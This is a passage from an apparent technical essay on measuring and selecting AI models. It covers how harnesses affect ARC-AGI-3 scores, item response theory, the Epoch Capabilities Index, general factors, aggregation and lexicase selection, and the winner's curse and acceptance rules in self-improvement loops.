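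Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at the launch, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. At that point the rules compared agents with the second-best of ten human players. The test's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in a later revision, uses the easier upper-median baseline and gives Opus 4.6 0.50%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, records 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the main results since the launch:

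| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (run by OpenAI) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

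The December figures come from Faisal's report.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with OpenAI's context management, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra has general intelligence, since the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world.

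### Does the model or the harness earn the score?

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model keeps between moves. In the *Standard harness*, which is the same for every provider, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* also keeps the model's internal reasoning and uses *compaction*, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation so the model can keep using them.

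OpenAI had argued for such features before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. It compares OpenAI's 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a nearly fivefold difference, so OpenAI's "tripled" probably refers to a different baseline.

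For Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize tested six reasoning settings, from none to maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

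The scores depend on the model as well as the harness. When both models had retained reasoning and compaction, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol only 38.3%. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% is misleading because it changes both the model and the harness. TNW admits making this mistake in its own launch coverage.

Each of these scores therefore measures a model and harness together. Even the Standard harness favours models that take good notes. A developer choosing a model for many products can compare models in the same harness, and preferably repeat the comparison in others, because the gaps between models can change with the harness. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with provider adapters. A developer who will deploy one fixed combination should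 test that combination.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the test. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In terms of Chollet's formula, the harness supplied priors. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible because general memory features give the model no hints about a game, although providers may offer features of different quality.

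One team's experience in the 2026 competition partly supports Chollet's suspicion of hand-built aids. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, one of the winners of a prize round that summer, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its agent. The team credited its gains to better base models and to a model that could process images as well as text. The benefit of image processing suggests that perception may also affect scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception governs results on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does, whereas The Decoder takes the 97.1% result as a sign that Opus 4.6 could perceive the games well enough, though one successful game is weak evidence for that. If models differ in how well they read the grids, some of the difference in their scores reflects perception more than learning efficiency.

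### General ability or preparation for the format?

ARC Prize attributes much of the progress to better general abilities. It said Opus 5 led because stronger logical reasoning helped it explore and plan in unfamiliar games. The model also translated puzzles into algebra, which ARC Prize said its testers had not seen before. ARC Prize reported that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. In a statement that OpenAI published with the launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change", including in how efficiently it learns.

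The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have prepared Opus 5 for this kind of game. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Even without access to the hidden games, it could have paid people to annotate solutions to similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploring and discovering rules. Anthropic had not explained the gain, and The Decoder had no direct evidence of such training.

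The best evidence for this explanation comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre, though he acknowledges that Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

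A model that learned the rules elsewhere before its first move would score as highly efficient on ARC-AGI-3, because it needs few actions. Chollet's formula would give it a lower score, because the formula counts that knowledge as priors. The test can therefore reward preparation that the definition is meant to discount.

Earlier scores also show that success in one format can carry over poorly to the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness caused some of that drop, but the model still scored far below 90% with OpenAI's settings. Astra's near-perfect results probably reflect both learning during play and training on similar games. Memorised answers cannot explain its results on games that the organisers withhold, and the notes it wrote during play show it working out particular mechanics. But training on similar games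 could have taught it which mechanics to expect.

A test in a new format would help separate general learning ability from preparation for the test, if developers had finished the models before they learned of the format. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The scores of models that already exist by then will be better evidence of general learning ability than the scores of later models whose developers have had time to prepare.

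## Combining many tests into one ability score

A candidate that does well in one format, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, may have general ability or may only be good at that format. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by giving each candidate a *battery*, a collection of different tests. In a battery of twenty tests, a skill that helps on only one adds little to the average score. But the developer then has twenty scores for each candidate and needs a rule for deciding which candidates to keep.

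### Rats bred on a single maze

A breeding experiment shows what can go wrong with a single test. In 1927 the psychologist Robert Tryon began to breed rats for the ability to learn a maze. As Hall recounts in *The Genetics of Behavior* (1951), Tryon started with 142 unselected rats. Each rat ran 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. Tryon mated the best rats of the best litters with one another and did the same with the worst. A machine put the rats into the maze and an electric recorder counted their errors, so nobody could influence a run by handling the animals. After seven generations, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped.

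Wahlsten (1972) gives the test's reliability as 0.95, where 1 means repeated measurements agree perfectly. Edward Tolman had earlier selected rats on a rough mixture of errors, running time and perfect runs, but gave up because the reliability of his maze test was close to zero. Combining several measures doesn't help much if the resulting score is mostly noise.

A consistent test doesn't necessarily measure intelligence. Tryon (1940) reported that ability in his maze correlated highly with ability in a second maze, so some of the advantage carried over to a similar problem. The evidence from other kinds of problem is much less favourable. In 1933 Krechevsky put rats from both lines in a box where the correct path changed at random, so that no strategy could work. According to Hall, the bright rats tended to try spatial rules, the dull rats tended to try visual ones, and unselected rats tried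 both about equally. When later researchers tested about 100 descendants of the two lines, the "dull" rats consistently did better at visual discrimination problems.

In 1949, L. V. Searle studied how the lines differed. According to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026), Searle and Krechevsky found that Tryon's rats differed from ordinary laboratory rats in visual discrimination, navigation strategies and motivation, among other things. Motivation alone could affect a maze score, since a rat keener on the reward has more reason to avoid blind alleys. Temperament may matter too. Tryon observed that the dull rats were more upset than the bright ones inside the maze, but less upset elsewhere.

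Duvelle and Grieves add that a rat could solve Tryon's maze by memorising a series of left and right turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats. Neither method requires a mental map. When Tolman and colleagues blocked a familiar route in a different maze in 1946, roughly equal numbers of bright and dull rats took the shortcut to the food. This is weak evidence, because rats have rarely taken the shortcut in later experiments.

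*Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an overview on Gwern.net, concludes that the breeding improved maze-running specifically, not general intelligence. In the terms used for AI candidates, Tryon had selected mainly for test-specific skill. To breed rats that learn well in general, a breeder would have to score them on several very different problems.

### From answers to an ability estimate

The simplest way to score a battery is to count the tasks that a candidate solves. This is unfair if candidates have taken different tasks, because some will have had easier ones. Psychologists who design exams deal with this through *item response theory*, which estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each candidate. In its two-parameter version,

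*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's *discrimination*, or how sharply the task separates strong candidates from weak ones. A candidate whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A candidate with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving it, since 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. A candidate with ability 0 has a 27% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 56% and 44%, so the result would be weak evidence of which candidate is better.

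The tester sees the answers and has to estimate the ability from them. The usual estimate is the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose three tasks have difficulties −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 1 each, and a candidate solves the first two and fails the third. The best estimate of its ability is about 0.8, because a candidate at that level has chances of 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45 of solving the three tasks, which add up to the two successes observed. With many candidates and tasks, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together.

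If all candidates take the same tasks and every task has the same discrimination, difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, which is identical to a simple count of correct answers. A candidate that solves only the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that solves only the easiest. If discriminations differ, the ranking depends on the sum of the discriminations of the solved tasks. The method is therefore most useful when candidates take different tasks. A developer can give a new candidate only part of the battery, or replace tasks that every candidate now solves, and still compare new candidates with older ones. However, the formula doesn't account for how a candidate solved a task, so cheating also raises the ability estimate.

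### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar method to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

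Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. The scale has no natural zero or unit; for example, adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published index rescales the scores to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

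Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimate with METR's *time horizon*, which was not part of the battery. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with data on only about ten models. This is fairly good evidence that a combined score is a better guide to other abilities than a typical single test.

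Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while several Claude models did worse. A developer who chose a coding agent by its overall capability could therefore reject a model that is better at coding.

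The data are also uneven, because many scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. The ECI uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings, such as levels of reasoning effort, which favours models tested in more settings. A developer running a selection loop can avoid both problems by testing every candidate the same way.

### Ability profiles

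Some researchers report a profile of several abilities alongside, or instead of, a single score. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. An AI system can earn up to 10 points in each of ten domains:

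| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile shows that GPT-5 gained nothing in long-term memory or speed, which the total of 57 does not show. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires an AI to match humans across the whole profile, so a high total would not be enough. It also criticises the definition for not stating whether performance in response to a prompt is sufficient.

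*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) notes that many models rely on long context windows or external retrieval to imitate lasting memory. A harness can supply this retrieval, which is another reason to test the model and harness together.

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) starts from what each task requires. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains the procedure. Written rubrics describe the levels on a set of scales, which cover demands for many kinds of reasoning and knowledge. Each task, taken from public benchmarks, gets a level on every scale according to what a fully competent solver would need. The tester then runs an AI system on the tasks and relates its successes and failures to these levels. For example, a system might solve most tasks up to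 a certain level of reasoning and few above it.

In item response theory, a task counts as hard if the tested candidates tend to fail it. ADeLe's demand levels come from the task itself, so they don't depend on who took the test. They also show what a benchmark measures. If a supposed reasoning test turns out to demand mainly specialist knowledge, a developer can leave it out of the reasoning score. Demand levels can also help predict whether a system will solve a task it has not attempted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses them to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. However, the quality of the profile depends on the rubrics and on whether their demands are the ones that make tasks hard for AI systems.

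### Is there a general factor among AI systems?

A single ability score makes most sense if candidates that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed that one *general factor*, g, explains why. This factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores.

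A simple formula shows how correlations produce such a figure. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of standardised scores that captures the most variation, accounts for

*(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K*

of the total. Four unrelated tests would give 25%, and four tests with correlations of 0.9 would give 92.5%.

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models. In an early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three correlated factors, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in a much larger set of models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). One factor did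 not fit their data well, so they added a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor was enough for ten widely used benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one dominant factor in eight Danish tests, and something close to one in collections of Scandinavian and English tests.

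Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how the factor changed as new kinds of model appeared. The main results are:

| Analysis | AI models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, models with complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
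| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Krakauer suggests that the factor weakened after September 2024 because models trained to reason step by step pulled ahead in mathematics but not in tests of recall. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it.

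All these studies found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. This doesn't by itself show that the models share one underlying ability, or that a developer can improve everything by selecting on a few tests.

One reason for doubt is that the factor depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose that four old models score (20, 30), (30, 20), (20, 20) and (30, 30) on coding and mathematics, so the two scores are uncorrelated. Four new models score 60 points higher on both tests, and their scores are also uncorrelated within the group. Across all eight models, however, the correlation is 0.97 and the first component explains about 99% of the variance, only because the new models are better at both subjects. Krakauer warns that real data mix early models that are bad at everything with late models that are good at everything.

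Candidates in a selection loop are usually much more alike than the models in these studies. They may all use the same frozen model with slightly different harnesses. Coding and mathematics scores can be strongly correlated across released models but uncorrelated across such candidates. The developer should therefore calculate the correlations between tests from the candidates' own scores.

Shared training can also produce a general factor. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A developer that puts more effort into all these benchmarks will raise its scores on all of them, and public tests that leak into the training data can have a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac concluded that "achievement" is a better word than "intelligence" for what the tests measure.

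A general factor can appear without a single general ability, even when the tests share no material. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate if each draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. In that case, selection on one test improves performance on the others only to the extent that they use the same small abilities. Krakauer notes evidence for a general factor in mice, and rats may have one too, but breeding rats for performance on a single maze still produced mostly a maze-specific advantage.

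### Choosing between uneven candidates

When the scores on a battery do not rise and fall together, the choice of *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines them, can decide which candidate survives. Take two candidates and three tests of coding, mathematics and memory:

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 |
| Memory | 10 | 60 |
| Mean | 63.3 | 61.7 |
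| Geometric mean | 43 | 62 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 |

The *geometric mean* of three scores is the cube root of their product. X has the higher mean, while Y has the higher geometric mean and the higher minimum.

The mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness, or even a complete lack of ability, in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the mean used in *A Definition of AGI* for this reason. Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain new information should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. A small change in the weights can also change which system wins. If memory counted for 36% of the total instead of a third, Y would win.

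Whether compensation is a fault depends on the work. If the deployed system will get equal numbers of separate coding, mathematics and memory tasks, X will complete more of them, and the mean is the right rule. If every job needs all three skills, failing at any one means failing the job. Assuming the scores are success rates and failures are independent, X completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8% of jobs and Y completes 23%. The geometric mean ranks candidates in the same order as this product.

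The rules also favour different improvements in later generations. One extra point in memory raises X's geometric mean by about 1.4, while one extra point in coding raises it by 0.16. Either change raises the ordinary mean by 0.33. Selecting by geometric mean therefore favours candidates that improve their weakest scores, which is useful if those weaknesses matter.

The geometric mean also has a drawback, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0 on the ten-domain profile, because neither scored any points for long-term memory storage. If a loop started from such a system, the score couldn't distinguish between its descendants until one of them made some progress on memory. The minimum has the same problem, and because it ignores every test except the one with the lowest score, it also depends heavily on the noise in one result.

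### Lexicase selection

Evolutionary computation has a method that avoids combining the scores at all. Lee Spector introduced *lexicase selection* in 2012 for breeding programs that need to respond in different ways to different inputs. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) gives the procedure for choosing one parent:

1. Put the tests in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first test.
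3. Among these, keep only the best on the next test, and continue in the same way.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If several remain after the last test, choose one of them at random.

The program shuffles the tests again each time it selects a parent. If X and Y are the only candidates, it selects X whenever coding or mathematics comes first, and Y whenever memory does. X is therefore selected about two thirds of the time and Y about one third. Combining parts of X and Y may then produce a candidate that is good at coding, mathematics and memory.

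*Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) notes that lexicase selection can favour specialists with a lower average. Suppose a third candidate, Z, scores 70, 70 and 55. Its mean, 65, and its geometric mean are the highest of the three, but it doesn't come first on any test, so lexicase selection never chooses it.

A variant called *epsilon-lexicase* also keeps candidates that score close to the best. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) explains that breeders use it when results are continuous scores instead of a few whole numbers. Continuous scores rarely tie exactly, so without a margin the first test would usually decide which candidate is selected. With a margin of 5 points, Z survives the memory test alongside Y and beats Y on the remaining tests. X then supplies two thirds of the parents and Z one third.

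Much of the evidence for lexicase selection comes from *genetic programming*, which evolves computer programs. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) reports that lexicase selection has often outperformed other selection methods at producing programs that pass a set of tests, and *Particularity* (2023) reports that it has sometimes solved problems that methods based on a single score could not. One reason for its success is that it keeps different kinds of specialist in the population. Another, according to *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017), is that it continually shifts selection towards candidates that do best on tests few others solve. These experiments don't show that it would work equally well for language-model agents, whose results vary more between attempts.

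Lexicase selection needs a separate result for every candidate on every test it uses. In the worst case, choosing N parents from N candidates with T tests takes on the order of T × N² comparisons, but running the candidates usually takes far more computation. *Down-sampled* lexicase reduces that computation by using only some of the tests for each selection.

Lexicase selection is also more vulnerable than averaging to a loophole in a single test. In a battery of 100 tests, a candidate that cheats on one can raise its mean score by at most 1 point. Under lexicase selection, if that candidate alone has the best result on that test, it becomes the parent whenever the test comes first, which happens in 1% of selections, even if it fails every other test.

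Lexicase selection only chooses parents. A developer who wants to deploy one system still has to pick it from the final population of specialists, and an aggregation rule that matches the intended work is better suited to that choice.

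## How much of a winning score is luck

A candidate's score is partly luck, whichever rule the developer uses to combine tests. Some of the luck comes from variation between the candidate's attempts, which averages out if the developer repeats the test. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, which may happen to suit one candidate, and only new tasks can average that out. The developer can estimate how much of the winner's lead is due to luck.

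### The best of K candidates

Suppose that the candidates' true averages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* points, the true spread. Each score also contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *e* points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the measured scores is σ = √(s² + e²). On average, the best of K candidates beats the population average by

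*measured lead = κ × σ*

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 3.85 for 10,000.

Only part of this lead is real. Let h² = s² / (s² + e²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. A high score is evidence of both ability and luck, in proportion to how much each contributes to the variance, so

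*true lead = h² × κ × σ*

The remainder, (1 − h²) × κ × σ, is the winner's curse. Animal breeders use the same relationship, called the *breeder's equation*, R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents exceed the average of their generation and R is how far their offspring exceed that average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the equation to AI systems that rewrite themselves.

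If 16 candidates have a true spread of 2 points and solve about half the tasks on a pass/fail test, each score has an error of 5 points with 100 tasks and 1.25 points with 1,600 tasks.

| | 100 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error, e | 5 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation of scores, σ | 5.39 | 2.36 |
| Real share of the variance, h² | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Winner's measured lead | 9.5 | 4.2 |
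| Winner's true lead | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The shorter test selects a less capable winner but gives it a much higher score. Even a perfect test would select a winner only 3.5 points above average, because no candidate is further above average than that.

h² is the reliability of the test. For Tryon's maze it was 0.95, so almost all of a winning rat's lead in that maze was real. But "real" here includes any consistent advantage, even one from cheating.

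Testing more candidates increases both the winner's true lead and the part of its measured lead that is due to luck. With an error of 5 points, going from 16 candidates to 10,000 raises the measured lead from 9.5 to 20.7 points and the true lead from 1.3 to 2.9. The true lead stays at 14% of the measured lead because true scores and errors are both normally distributed. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, that share can shrink towards zero.

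A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more candidates and more tasks. With 1,600 runs and the same true spread of 2 points, the options include:

| Candidates | Tasks each | Error | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25 | 10 | 23.9 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 5 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 200 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Testing about 8 candidates is best here, although testing 64 would produce by far the highest winning score. But if the true spread were 10 points, 64 candidates would give a true lead of 16.6 points and 4 would give only 10.0, so a short test is good enough when candidates differ a lot.

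### Changes that compete with the current version

Many loops compare new candidates with the current version, or *incumbent*, and keep the best candidate if it scores higher. This rule is called *greedy acceptance*. It makes the winner's curse worse if most changes are harmful, because a harmful change can beat the incumbent only by luck.

Suppose a change lowers the true score by 5 points and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. The change will still appear to beat the current system 16% of the time. In those cases, noise has added 7.6 points on average, so the developer measures an average gain of 2.6 points from a change that does harm. If the loop tries four equally harmful changes with independent errors and keeps the best, the chance of accepting one rises to 50%. With fresh tasks in each generation, the system would lose about 2.5 points per generation on average, even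 though every accepted change appeared to help.

Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the error, because only tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. The error is then about √(v/n), where n is the number of tasks and v is the variance of the difference on a single task. In Hu and Tang's experiments, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. At v = 0.1, the error is 7.9 points with 16 tasks and 2.0 with 256.

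All candidates in a generation share one part of this error. If the incumbent was unlucky on these tasks, every candidate looks better by comparison. This doesn't affect which candidate ranks first, but it affects whether the loop accepts the winner.

### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang studied small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop chose among them using a *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 items, which it reused for all 20 generations. Hu and Tang measured the real result on another 600 held-out items.

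Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each setting eight times. The results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points, were:

| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | The same, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
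| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. In the 16-item runs on Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy did not improve.

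The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce larger real gains. This held for both models on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was small enough to be chance. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K, so there may have been few good instructions to find, even with a larger selection set. Hu and Tang also expected 16-item loops to make the model worse on Banking77, as in their earlier exploratory runs, but the average loss of 0.6 points was not significant.

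They also expected stricter acceptance rules to beat greedy acceptance. One rule used data from earlier runs to estimate each change's true effect, and accepted the change only if both this estimate and the measured gain were positive. Another picked the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. With 16 items, these rules finished 2.1 and 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, though both differences could be chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

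One possible explanation is what Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. After a lucky candidate becomes the incumbent, later candidates have to beat its inflated score on the same items, which can make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Consistent with this, changes accepted against a previously selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points with 16 items, less than the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh items. But the experiment did not isolate the cause, and in a small exploratory test, drawing new items for each generation did not raise the final gain.

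The value of the early changes probably matters too, because the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction usually helped on TREC, while most later rewrites did harm. A rule that rejects good early changes for lack of evidence can do more harm than it prevents by rejecting bad ones later.

Reported gains were also too high with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. The first four 16-item runs on each task started from an already competent instruction, and their reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and changed by 0.0 on Banking77.

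Hu and Tang also tested two established prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, about twice the real gain of 19.2. On Banking77, they showed a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. A larger validation set did not clearly improve GEPA's real results, because a small set let it try many more programs on the same budget. MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of instructions, gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

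The exact numbers from these experiments don't carry over to self-rewriting coding agents. The experiments changed only instructions, and the largest model used to write them had 27 billion parameters. None of the tasks involved agents or writing code. Agents vary more between attempts, which would increase the winner's curse if the real differences between candidates stayed the same. But new harness code might also produce larger real differences than new instructions do.

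### PACE: demanding evidence before accepting a change

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test for deciding whether to accept a change. It treats the decision as a series of bets:

1. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks. PACE ignores any task that both solve or both fail.
2. PACE starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of its current money on the candidate each time.
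3. If only the candidate solves a task, the money grows by half. If only the incumbent solves it, the money halves.
4. PACE accepts the change as soon as it has 20 units. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the change.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the expected amount of money never exceeds 1 unit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%. The developer can check after every task and stop early without raising this limit. Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20 units, because 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins in total.

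Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that rewrote their prompts, using 40 tasks to select changes and 120 others to check the results. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance removed it but also accepted other changes, and 30–42% of all the changes it accepted did not help on the 120 check tasks. PACE accepted only that improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72–100% did not help, while PACE accepted fewer than one.

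Useless changes don't always do much damage. In the second experiment, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points, but the middle model's drop was within the noise and the largest model did not get worse. In the first experiment, a simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE, although PACE can save runs by stopping early. When Shawn reduced the planted improvement to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while greedy acceptance gained all 18.

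This helps reconcile Shawn's results with Hu and Tang's. Strict rules work well when the real improvements are large enough to pass the test and everything else is noise, but badly when progress depends on improvements too small for the test to confirm. Hu and Tang did not include PACE in their pre-registered runs, but they point out that a 16-item set rarely provides the eight or more net wins PACE requires.

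The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless changes could accept up to five on average. If a developer picks the best of 16 candidates before testing it, the limit no longer holds even for that one decision. If 16 useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 56% of the time.

### Correcting the reported gain

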